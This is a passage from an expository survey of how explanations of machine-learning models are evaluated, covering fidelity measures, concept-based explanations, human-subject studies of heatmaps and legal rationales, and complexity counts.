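Infidelity depends heavily on which changes the researcher draws, and a different choice can reverse the ranking of two attributions for the same model and applicant. If the researcher removes one fact at a time, the applicant with all four facts stays approved every time. An attribution that gives every fact a score of zero therefore has an infidelity of 0, the best possible, while one that gives each fact 0.25 has an infidelity of 0.0625. If the researcher instead removes each fact with a probability of one half, all 16 combinations are equally likely. The attribution of zeros then has an infidelity of 0.5625, and the equal shares have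 an infidelity of 0.125.

A simpler check is whether the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline. For this applicant and a baseline with no facts in their favour, the difference is 1. Four scores of 0.25 pass the check, but so does a score of 1 for income and 0 for the other three facts. Some attribution methods guarantee the right total by design, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that these methods pass the check trivially.

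### Removing features and retraining

The tests so far run the original model on inputs with pieces missing, which it may never have met in training. Remove and retrain, or ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids this by training a new model on the altered data. The researcher ranks the features of every example, replaces the top share $t$ with an uninformative value in both the training and the test data, and trains a model from scratch. The measure is the loss of accuracy:

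$$\text{ROAR}(t)=\text{acc}(f)-\text{acc}(f_t)$$

where $f_t$ is the retrained model. If accuracy falls further than it does when features are removed at random, the ranking has found features that carry useful information.

This requires retraining for every attribution method and every value of $t$. It also measures something slightly different, because $f_t$ is not the model that the attribution describes. Suppose again that everyone with a steady income owns a home and nobody else does. An attribution correctly reports that the lender's model uses income, and the researcher blanks out income for everyone. A new model can learn the same decisions from home ownership, so accuracy does not fall and the correct attribution looks wrong. Which values are blank can also reveal the decision. If an attribution always ranks income first for approved applicants and debt first for refused ones, the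 new model can learn to approve anyone whose income is blank.

### Overlap with a known ground truth

When researchers know which features a model uses, they can compare an attribution with them directly. A common measure is intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}(E,G)=\frac{|E\cap G|}{|E\cup G|}$$

$E$ is the set of features that the explanation highlights, and $G$ is the set that the model uses. For an applicant whose only favourable facts are a steady income (A) and low debt (B), $G$ contains A and B. The explanation "A" scores 1/2, and "A and C" scores 1/3.

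Even full knowledge of a model may not determine what $G$ should be. For the applicant with all four facts, $G$ could be A and B, the other pair, or all four, and the explanation "A and B" would score 1, 0 or 0.5 respectively.

Researchers seldom know $G$ for a real model, so they train models with a known $G$. For *M4*, a benchmark for attribution methods, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) painted patches on photographs and reversed the labels of the patched images. A network trained on these images has to use the patches to predict the labels, so a faithful attribution should highlight them. On one network, three attribution methods scored between 0.998 and 1.000 for matching the patches, while random attributions scored about 0.08. The scores clearly separated the three methods from random attributions but hardly differed among the methods themselves.

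Planting a feature does not guarantee that the model relies on it. Baer and colleagues point out that researchers usually infer this reliance from the model's high accuracy, which it might have reached in another way. For the same reason, *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) keeps overlap separate from fidelity. It compares heatmaps with the known positions of lesions in synthetic mammograms and calls a good match "plausibility". If a network detected lesions from an artefact elsewhere in the image, a heatmap that marked the artefact would be faithful but implausible.

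### Unfamiliar inputs and fill-in values

A model needs a value for every feature, so "removing" a feature means replacing its value. Researchers may turn pixels grey or swap words for a placeholder, and the resulting input can be unlike anything in the training data. The output may then change because the input is unusual rather than because information is missing.

The results of *M4* suggest that this effect can be large. On the same network, removing pixels in a random order produced an average drop of 0.599, compared with 0.628 for the order given by GradCAM, a widely used heatmap method. Almost any damage to the image lowered the output, whether or not the damaged pixels mattered. Subtracting one curve from the other largely corrected for this, since both orders damage the image. On that measure, the random order scored 0.008 and GradCAM 0.424.

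Model developers could also exploit unfamiliar inputs to hide a model's dependence on undesirable features. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers did this by changing how a model behaved on unrealistic inputs. The model still used those features to make decisions on realistic inputs.

The choice of fill-in value alone can determine the result. If removing income means setting it to "no", the model rejects the applicant who has only a steady income and low debt, so income looks essential. If it means filling in the most common value, and most of the lender's customers have a steady income, the applicant stays approved and income looks irrelevant.

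Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, tried to choose fill-in values systematically for models that read documents using the text, the layout and the page image. For each kind of input, they tried several fill-in values, replaced between 10% and 80% of the features at random, and kept the value that hurt performance least. They reasoned that every fill-in value removes information, so any extra damage probably comes from the input looking unnatural. The best choices were a placeholder for a hidden word for text and an average image for images. The argument is sensible but not conclusive, because a fill-in value could also do little damage by leaving some of the information in place.

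Sometimes the purpose of an explanation favours a particular replacement value. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed finding the reasons that US lenders must give in a refusal notice by replacing the applicant's details with those of an approved reference profile. Their illustration used a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile much closer to the cut-off, because the notice is supposed to show applicants where they fell short of qualifying, and few of them need to match a strong applicant to get a loan.

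### Scores that mix fidelity with compactness

Baer and colleagues note that common removal tests measure a blend of fidelity and compactness. An attribution does well on a deletion curve when a few features account for most of the output, which can be a property of the model rather than of the attribution. If a model's output depends on a single feature, an accurate ranking makes the curve drop to its minimum at the first step. If the output is the average of 100 equally important features, every ranking produces a slow, straight decline. A perfect explanation of the second model therefore scores worse than a perfect explanation of the first.

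Without a limit on size, sufficiency and comprehensiveness have the opposite bias. In the lending example, the rationale that lists all four facts has perfect scores on both, although it doesn't show the applicant how the facts combine. DeYoung and colleagues, who introduced the two measures in 2020, average them over rationales of several sizes, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. This penalises attributions that need many words to reach a good score. It would also penalise any explanation of the lender's decision, because for the applicant with all four facts, every single-fact rationale has the worst possible score on both measures.

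### How far the measures agree

Conflicts like those in the lending example can also occur with rules that don't have two routes to approval. Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four yes/no inputs and wrote three attributions for one of its outputs. A different attribution scored best on each of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. This example proves that the measures can conflict, but finding out how often they do requires experiments on real models.

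Li and colleagues made an early attempt to find out in *M4*, which tested attribution methods on nine image networks and five language models. The table gives their results for ResNet-50, a standard image network. GradCAM builds its heatmap from a network's late layers, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad are based on how the output responds to small changes in the pixels. "Consensus" is the similarity between an attribution and the same method's average attribution across several networks.

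| Method | Deletion drop (higher is better) | Area between curves (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) | Consensus (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 2.496 | 0.835 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 2.373 | 0.812 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 2.323 | 0.820 |

Each of the three attribution methods came first on at least one measure, and none was consistently the most faithful, even within a single family of networks. Across all the networks and methods, the deletion drop was almost unrelated to infidelity and consensus. Its correlation with the area between the curves was only 0.29, even though that area is partly calculated from the deletion drop. The other three measures agreed moderately with one another, with absolute correlations between 0.44 and 0.59.

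In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison of 17 attribution methods and 20 measures, 11 of which they classed as measures of fidelity. They tested how often the measures agreed on a method's rank significantly more than random rankings would. On images, the measures usually agreed about KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, but for four other methods they agreed more than chance in only about 27% of cases. These figures also include measures of stability and complexity, so they do not show how much the fidelity measures alone disagreed. The amount of disagreement varied little between networks or datasets.

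*DocXEval*, from October 2026, found more agreement. Saifullah and colleagues compared 13 attribution methods on four document-reading models and eight datasets. Five measures ranked the methods similarly, including the deletion drop, the area between the curves and sufficiency. Two others, infidelity and monotonicity, agreed with none of the other measures. Infidelity gave almost every method nearly the same score. Monotonicity is a pass-or-fail test of whether the output changes steadily as features are removed in order, and most explanations failed it because slight noise is enough to break the pattern.

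The five measures that agreed all replaced features with the same fill-in values and grouped them in the same way, so some of their agreement may come from this shared procedure. If so, they would also share its errors. Occlusion's ranking as the most faithful method overall may also partly reflect the procedure, because occlusion scores a feature by replacing it and recording how the output changes, which is close to what the tests do. Li and colleagues noticed a similar overlap between LIME and their removal tests. Infidelity had agreed moderately with two other measures in *M4*, so its failure to agree here suggests that agreement in one setting does not reliably predict agreement in another.

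Some conflicts depend on what the explanation is for, so more experiments cannot resolve them. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant whose refusal has four causes. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the model's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments raise it by 3, and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The Wells Fargo method divides the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each of the first two causes, so a notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. That notice is faithful as a division of responsibility but a poor guide to what the applicant should fix, because correcting either of the first two causes alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. If the record of heavy credit use were an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

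### Explanations built from concepts

Heatmaps show which regions of an image a network relied on, but not what it recognised there. Concept-based explanations are meant to add that information by describing a decision in terms of parts such as tyres and headlights. A program finds each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity and scores its importance for each class.

Kumar and Ahuja reject removal tests for concept-based explanations because deleting a concept has the same problems as deleting a pixel. Instead, they compare the network's outputs with outputs computed from the explanation, much as researchers do with a surrogate model. This requires a mapping from concepts to outputs, and the choice of mapping can distort the result.

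Two earlier methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP, used the concepts to rebuild the network's internal activity and then passed the result through the network's final layer. ConceptSHAP trained an extra neural network to do the rebuilding. Neither method used the importance scores in this process, although users see these scores as part of the explanation. The extra steps could therefore produce good results even if the importance scores were wrong.

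Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, SURF, uses only what is in the explanation:

$$\hat y_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{i,k}\,c_{i,k}$$

Here $c_{i,k}$ is how strongly concept $k$ for class $i$ is present, $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the concept's importance, and $\hat y_i$ is the predicted score for the class. The error is measured over all classes, both in the raw scores and in the probabilities. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences, so it runs from 0 when the outputs are identical to 1 when they are completely different.

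They tested the three mappings on explanations of known quality. The best explanation consisted of the final layer's own weights. They then replaced its importance scores with random numbers, and finally replaced the concepts as well. The table shows how often each mapping gave the same top class as the network, with the probability error in brackets.

| Mapping | True weights | Random importances | Everything random |
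|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 100% (0.000) | 100% (0.000) | 3.3% (0.882) |
| ConceptSHAP | 9.0% (0.865) | 9.0% (0.865) | 97.6% (0.125) |
| SURF | 100% (0.000) | 97.5% (0.862) | 1.3% (0.883) |

ICE's mapping failed to detect the random importances, and ConceptSHAP's mapping gave the completely random explanation a much better score than the true one. Only SURF's probability error rose at each step, though the last increase was small. SURF's top-class agreement stayed at 97.5% with random importances, so matching the network's top class is weak evidence that an explanation matches the rest of the network's output.

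The same problem appeared when Kumar and Ahuja used SURF to compare seven existing methods, allowing each five concepts per class. One method was a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent another network's internal activity with a few active features.

| Method | Same top class | Probability error |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
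| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 |

The first four methods are almost tied when judged by the top class, with HU-MCD slightly ahead of them. The methods differ more on the probabilities, where the sparse autoencoder is clearly the most faithful and ICE is far behind. Even the sparse autoencoder's error is substantial. On the task of estimating a person's age from a photograph, its reconstruction differed from the network's estimate by 3.67 years on average.

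SURF also changed an earlier ranking, in which HU-MCD scored as more faithful than MCD on a removal test run by HU-MCD's developers. With SURF, HU-MCD was more faithful only when both methods used few concepts, and MCD was more faithful when they used many. For several other methods, adding concepts barely reduced the error or even increased it, so longer explanations were not always more faithful.

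The test of the three mappings somewhat favoured SURF. SURF computes a weighted sum, as a network's final layer does, so it was bound to score the true weights as perfect. SURF does not work for earlier layers, where the route from concepts to outputs is more complicated. Kumar and Ahuja prefer a simple mapping because it represents the calculation a reader would have to do mentally to get from the explanation to the output, but they did not test whether readers do anything like it.

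## Does higher fidelity lead to better understanding?

Suppose a loan officer memorises the surrogate "approve anyone with a steady income and low debt" and applies it without error. They will correctly predict what the lender's model decides for 13 of the 16 kinds of applicant, which is the surrogate's fidelity. When a rule is short enough to apply by hand, higher fidelity leads directly to better predictions. This is not guaranteed with attributions, because they show which inputs mattered but not how the model used them. A reader can still predict the model wrongly from a perfectly accurate attribution. The experiments that compare fidelity scores with human performance have mostly used attributions, usually as heatmaps over images.

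### Comparisons of existing heatmaps

In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) asked 62 crowd workers whether partly hidden faces were happy or angry. Each image showed only the pixels that an attribution method scored highest, from the top 5% up in steps to 60%. The researchers also ran a face classifier on the masked images to compute a score much like an insertion test. People did best with pixels chosen by Guided Backpropagation, whose heatmaps mostly trace edges, and worst with those chosen by plain gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to each pixel. The classifier's scores did not rank the methods consistently, and plain gradients came first at some mask sizes.

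However, the workers were judging the face, not the classifier, and edges may have helped them because people easily recognise outlines of faces. The classifier was also less accurate than always answering "happy" would have been. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019), an earlier account of the same experiment, reports that the classifier got about 59% of 114 happy and angry faces right, compared with 61% for always answering "happy". A ranking that depends on such a model's accuracy is likely to be unstable regardless of how good the heatmaps are.

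Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, set a task closer to everyday use. They showed 320 laypeople a photograph, the label an image network had given it and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap from GradCAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that give the label the highest confidence. Others saw a heatmap from a separate program that marks the most eye-catching object without using the network. A final group saw the three most similar training images with the same label. The table shows how many labels people judged correctly, including labels for photographs that the researchers had subtly altered to fool the network.

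| What people saw besides the label | Everyday photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday photographs, the heatmap made without using the network worked about as well as the two that explained it. Similar images helped more than the heatmaps. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a later review of experiments with heatmaps, also found that other kinds of explanation usually did better. On dog breeds, which most people can't tell apart, people were less accurate with either Extremal Perturbation or similar images than with the confidence score alone.

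Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether people did better on photographs whose heatmaps had higher computed scores. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for GradCAM on everyday photographs, and close to zero in the other cases (−0.12 to 0.07). However, the scores measured how well a heatmap overlapped with a box that people had drawn around the object, which Lago and colleagues call plausibility. The correlations therefore provide little evidence about fidelity to the network. People often judged a label correctly when the heatmap barely touched the object, presumably because they could see the object themselves.

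Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, did measure fidelity, and they asked people to predict the network instead of judging the picture. They recruited 1,150 people and analysed about 240 for each of three tasks:

- Huskies and wolves, with a network that relied on the background, such as snow or grass.
- Two families of leaves that laypeople can't easily distinguish.
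- Kit foxes and red foxes, where the network had got half the images wrong.

Participants studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. They did this three times. Most of them also studied heatmaps alongside the images, but nobody saw a heatmap during the tests, so heatmaps could help only by teaching people something that applied to new images. The table shows accuracy relative to people who studied no heatmaps, so 1.34 means 34% more correct predictions. Asterisks mark the methods that were reliably better than no heatmap.

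| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Heatmap unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Colin and colleagues compared these figures with each method's deletion score. The relationship was weak and, if anything, negative. On the first two tasks, some of the least useful heatmaps were among the most faithful by that measure. Simpler heatmaps, meaning those that compress to a smaller image file, were more useful on the husky and wolf task, but the results for the leaf task were inconclusive.

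Neither fidelity nor simplicity explained why every method failed on the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect the methods failed because heatmaps show which parts of an image influenced a network, but not which features it detected there. If a heatmap highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the reader doesn't know which ear shape the network associates with which fox. In support of this, they found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

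In the most recent of these comparisons, *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) showed heatmaps from GradCAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME to 166 graduates in information or communication technology. For each of 12 image classes, participants saw three examples with heatmaps, then estimated how often the network classified that class correctly and predicted which of six further images it would get right.

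| | GradCAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimating accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Monotonicity (higher is better) | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |

GradCAM users gave the best estimates, although Guided Backpropagation scored best on two of the three fidelity measures and on four of the seven measures overall. GradCAM's advantage was small, and because every group saw heatmaps, the study can't show whether any of the three heatmap methods helped. Satisfaction and trust did not differ between the groups.

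Kares and colleagues then tested whether, within each method, people gave better estimates for classes whose heatmaps scored better. Better deletion scores went with better estimates for Guided Backpropagation and LIME. However, better insertion scores went with worse estimates for LIME, as did better monotonicity scores for Guided Backpropagation. For GradCAM, none of the three fidelity measures was reliably related to how good the estimates were. These results come from 21 separate tests on only 12 classes, so some may be due to chance. The scores might also appear to affect the estimates when they don't, because a class that the network often gets wrong might have both unusual heatmap scores and an accuracy that people find hard to guess.

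### What else differs between heatmaps

None of these four studies could isolate the effect of fidelity, because the heatmaps also differed in other ways. GradCAM colours a broad patch of the image, LIME cuts out whole segments, and Guided Backpropagation draws thin lines. If people do better with GradCAM, the reason may be that it is more faithful, that a patch is easier to read than thin lines, or that it covers a different amount of the image. The negative relationship that Colin and colleagues observed could arise even if fidelity does not hinder understanding, because the less faithful methods may produce heatmaps that are easier to read.

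People's own eyesight also complicates the results, because someone who can see that a photograph shows a teapot doesn't need an accurate heatmap to judge the label "teapot". Colin and colleagues limited this problem by choosing unfamiliar leaves and by balancing right and wrong answers in the animal tasks, but their heatmaps still differed in appearance. Baer and colleagues add that the methods being compared often had similar fidelity scores, so any effect on people might have been too small to detect.

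### An experiment that changed only fidelity

To separate fidelity from these other influences, Baer and colleagues used curves that meant nothing to the participants and heatmaps that differed only in accuracy. Each curve was a computer-generated random wiggle with one added peak or valley, which was placed at random and took up 15% of the curve's length. A simulated AI put curves with an added peak in class A and those with an added valley in class B. The wiggle had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could not easily pick out the added one by eye.

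The heatmap was a coloured band over part of the curve. At 100% correctness, the band covered the added peak or valley. To make it less correct, the researchers slid it left or right, so that at 70% correctness, 70% of the band lay over the peak or valley and 30% lay beside it. The band's width, colours and smoothness stayed the same. Even a perfectly placed band showed only where to look, so participants had to work out for themselves from the curve that a peak meant A and a valley meant B.

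All 200 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and each saw bands of only one level of correctness. They made 20 practice predictions, learning the AI's answer after each one, then 20 test predictions without feedback. The bands stayed visible throughout, unlike the heatmaps in the experiment by Colin and colleagues. Guessing would give an average accuracy of 0.50.

| Correctness of the highlights | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | People who could name the rule |
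|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

Before collecting data, Baer and colleagues registered five comparisons between these groups. For each pair, they first tested whether accuracy was lower with the less correct highlights. Finding no drop might only mean that the study was too small, so they also tested whether the data ruled out a drop of 0.10 (two extra mistakes in 20 predictions) or more.

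| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −0.066 | −0.148 to 0.017 | Inconclusive |
| 70% against 100% | −0.146 | −0.222 to −0.070 | Lower |
| 55% against 100% | −0.165 | −0.240 to −0.090 | Lower |
| 70% against 85% | −0.081 | −0.142 to −0.019 | Lower |
| 55% against 70% | −0.019 | −0.070 to 0.032 | No drop as large as 0.10 |

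The comparison of 85% with 100% failed both tests. Its confidence interval runs from a slight improvement to about three extra mistakes in 20, so the reduction in correctness may have had no effect or done real harm. The researchers had planned for a standard deviation of 0.173, but accuracy in the 100% group varied much more. With the variation they found, a study would need roughly 125 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.066.

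Baer and colleagues describe a threshold pattern in which accuracy fell as correctness went from 100% to 70%, then levelled off. The levelling off is less informative than it looks, because people at 70% already averaged 0.544, only 0.044 above chance, so their accuracy had little room to fall further. Their scores also varied only slightly more than they would have from guessing on 20 questions, which would give a standard deviation of about 0.11. Above 70%, the estimated drops of 0.066 and 0.081 are so similar that a steady decline fits the data as well as a sudden one. The experiment therefore shows that highlights with a 30% error were nearly useless for this task, but it doesn't identify a level of correctness above which errors are harmless.

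### Who learned the rule

With fully correct highlights, 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test predictions right, while many of the others did little better than chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Lower fidelity thus reduced the average because fewer people worked out how to predict the AI, rather than because everyone did slightly worse. Those who worked it out tended to do so early. In the 100% group, average accuracy during practice was clearly above chance by the seventh prediction, but it never reached that level in the other three groups.

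It is unclear why more than half the participants failed with perfect highlights. Some may not have understood what the highlights were for. When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described only the coloured band and not the curve, saying, for example, that the AI focused on the hot areas.

Answers to the same question showed that people who predicted the AI accurately could not always explain it. Of the 23 accurate predictors in the 100% group, 12 named the rule correctly, nine named a wrong one and two named none. The 11 who didn't name it correctly may have learned to associate shapes with classes without being able to say so, or they may have found an abstract curve hard to describe. The reverse also happened in the 85% group, where nine of the 17 people who named the rule made fewer than 16 correct predictions, perhaps because they knew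 what to look for but the highlights were slightly off. More people named the rule at 85% correctness than at 100%, so a study that measured understanding only by asking for the rule would have found no disadvantage at 85%.

Participants' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to how accurately they could predict the AI. When the highlights were fully correct, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55%, although hardly anyone in those two groups could predict it. Five ratings, including helpfulness and completeness, correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 when the highlights were fully correct, but most of these correlations were close to zero at lower levels of correctness. Even with fully correct highlights, the ratings correlated with accuracy only among people who predicted well (0.21 to 0.33), and not among the rest (−0.15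 to 0.10). These subgroups were small, but the pattern suggests that people who don't understand a model can't be relied on to say so.

The experiment's tight control makes it informative but also limits how far its results apply. It used a simple rule that was always right instead of a real model, and the only error in the highlights was that they were too far to one side. Real attributions may scatter importance over irrelevant features or miss one of several relevant ones, and people may tolerate those errors better or worse. The experiment also measured correctness as overlap with a known region, whereas researchers usually test real attributions by removing features. Finally, every group saw highlights. People in the 70% group may have done badly because the highlights gave them too little information or because they drew attention to the wrong place, and a group without highlights would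 have helped to separate these explanations.

### Large and small differences in fidelity

Large differences in fidelity do seem to matter. Besides their own results, Baer and colleagues cite three experiments in which deliberately wrong explanations made people worse at classifying birds, recognising architectural styles and solving logic puzzles. The participants were using an AI's advice, so the wrong explanations may have changed how much they trusted the AI rather than how well they understood it. The experiments also compared only right and wrong explanations, with nothing of intermediate fidelity.

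It is still unclear whether small differences in fidelity matter. This affects most published comparisons, because researchers routinely present a new attribution method as better when it beats an older one by a few points on a fidelity measure. Nobody knows how such a gain translates into the percentages that Baer and colleagues used. In the study by Kares and colleagues, Guided Backpropagation scored 0.069 on deletion and GradCAM scored 0.127, but this gap could correspond to a large or a tiny difference in how well the heatmaps point to what the network used. Insertion ranked the two methods the other way round, so it isn't even clear which was more faithful.

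There are at least two possible explanations for why small gains in fidelity were not linked to better human performance. People may be able to tolerate slightly inaccurate attributions, or the experiments may have been too small and their heatmaps too different in appearance to reveal the harm. The inconclusive comparison between 85% and 100% is compatible with either explanation. Developers therefore have no good evidence that slightly raising a fidelity score helps readers, or that slightly lowering it is harmless.

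### Legal reasons that score well but convince nobody

An expert may also reject an explanation because it is unconvincing, whatever its fidelity. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing people find an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, found explanations whose computed scores showed the opposite combination. They trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find that someone's rights had been violated. Two methods, MaRC and ISR, then extracted the passages that supposedly accounted for each prediction. MaRC learns which words to keep, while ISR tries several attribution methods on each document and picks the passages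 that affect the output most.

A legal expert read the extracted passages from ten cases without the surrounding text. The expert judged whether the passages supported a finding of violation and whether they were enough to reach one. The table compares these judgments with sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores, which Namazov and colleagues rescaled so that higher is better for both.

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Cases that failed both of the expert's tests |
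|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.25 | 0.45 | not judged |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |

MaRC had by far the best computed scores, but the expert still found most of its passages neither supportive nor sufficient. The expert's main complaint was that they were incomprehensible. Many were broken snippets such as "stated that, based", and others were stray dates or stopped just before the important word. A second expert had marked the relevant passages in the same cases by hand, mostly as whole paragraphs. The first expert found these selections far more sufficient, even though they were shorter in total than MaRC's, at 3,959 tokens (words or parts of words) against 5,183. The human selections were also divided into fewer pieces, 91 against MaRC's 168, which partly explains the difference.

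The study shows that a method can score well on fidelity and produce text that a specialist can't use, but ten cases and one judge are too few to estimate reliably how often this happens. The method with the higher scores also did slightly better with the expert, so computed scores and expert judgment don't always conflict. MaRC's scores are less impressive than they appear, because it chooses words by optimising sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two properties that the scores measure.

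The expert's verdict doesn't show whether the explanations or the classifier were at fault. If the classifier based its predictions on dates and section numbers, the snippets described it accurately, and a lawyer would be right to find its reasons worthless. If the snippets scored well only because deleting them produced strange text, they misrepresented the classifier and also confused the reader. The remove-and-retrain test, which avoids this problem, ranked ISR above MaRC, while the other two measures ranked MaRC higher.

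## How complexity and compactness are computed

An explanation can match a model closely and still be too long or complicated to use, so researchers also compute a complexity measure, a number meant to indicate how hard a model or explanation is to understand. Most are counts, such as the number of rules in a model or features in an explanation. These counts are easy to compute, but they depend heavily on what the researcher chooses to count and how the model is written down.

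### Counting the parts of a model

A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. Its usual size is the number of coefficients that are not zero:

$$\|w\|_0=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\mathbf{1}[w_j\neq 0]$$

Here $w_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ and $p$ is the number of features. A coefficient of 0.001 adds as much to this count as a coefficient of 5.

A decision tree asks a series of questions, or tests, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Researchers count its leaves, its nodes (tests and leaves together) or its depth, which is the largest number of tests on any path. They can also compute the average number of tests per input:

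$$\bar d=\sum_{\ell}P(\ell)\,d(\ell)$$

where $P(\ell)$ is the share of inputs that end at leaf $\ell$ and $d(\ell)$ is the number of tests on the way there. For a list of rules, the usual counts are the number of rules, the total number of conditions and the average number of conditions per rule.

The lender's model approves applicants who have a steady income (A) and low debt (B), or a home (C) and a long credit history (D). This is two rules with four conditions in total. As a tree, the model could test A first, and then B if the applicant has a steady income. Applicants who fail either test are then tested for C and, if they have a home, for D. This tree has seven leaves. If all 16 kinds of applicant are equally common, eight kinds need two tests, six need three and two need four, so an applicant needs 2.6 tests on average and four at most.

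The table shows six ways of writing this model. All of them give the same decision for every applicant.

| Notation | Size |
|---|---|
| Approve if A and B, or if C and D | 2 rules, 4 conditions |
| Refuse anyone who lacks A and C, A and D, B and C, or B and D | 4 rules, 8 conditions |
| Decision tree | 7 leaves, 6 tests, depth 4 |
| Flowchart whose branches can rejoin | 4 tests, depth 4 |
| Formula $AB+CD-ABCD$, with 1 for yes and 0 for no | 3 non-zero coefficients |
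| Neural network with two hidden units | 9 non-zero weights and thresholds |

The model has twice as many rules when the rules give reasons for refusal as when they give reasons for approval, although both versions average two conditions per rule. The tree is longer than the flowchart because the questions about C and D appear in it twice. The order of the questions also affects the tree's size, since a tree in which C always comes straight after A needs eight leaves instead of seven. A difference in size between two models may therefore come from how they were written rather than what they compute.

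A model can also look simple by one count and complex by another. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, built a neural network for tables of data whose prediction is a weighted sum of learned features, most of which they could describe with a short rule. The rules averaged 2.4 conditions across seven datasets, and the researchers call each one simple to understand. But on a dataset about types of forest cover, an average of 115 features were active per decision, with 2.2 conditions per rule, so a reader would have to go through about 250 conditions to follow one prediction. The model for a dataset of spam emails had the longest rules of the seven, with three conditions each, but by far the fewest active features, 3.3 on average, so a reader would need about ten conditions.

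### Counting the work of one prediction

Another approach, which works for any kind of model, is to count the steps needed to compute a prediction. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) did this for decision trees, neural networks and logistic regressions, which are linear models that output a probability. They rewrote each kind of model's prediction step in plain Python and used a tracing function to count every arithmetic and yes/no operation as the code ran. They then compared the totals with how well 1,000 people could work out the models' outputs by hand.

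At each test in a tree, the program reads a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf, and chooses a branch. An input that passed through five tests needed 17 operations and one that passed through ten needed 32, which fits the formula $3d+2$, where $d$ is the number of tests. By this formula, the lender's tree takes 8 operations for an applicant with a steady income and low debt, and 14 for an applicant who needs all four tests. The number of leaves doesn't show this difference because it describes the whole tree rather than one applicant's path. Logistic regressions and neural networks needed the same number of operations for every input.

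The operation count measures different kinds of model in the same unit, but it counts operations equally even when some are much harder for a person than others. One logistic regression in the study required multiplying −220 by −0.09, which counts as one arithmetic operation. Checking whether the program has reached a leaf of a decision tree also counts as one operation, although someone looking at a drawing of the tree would do it without noticing. Slack and colleagues recorded arithmetic and yes/no operations separately, though, so a researcher could weight them differently.

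### Measuring what a model computes

Complexity measures can avoid the problem of notation altogether by using only a model's inputs and outputs. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, proposed three measures of this kind. They start from the fact that any prediction function can be split into parts:

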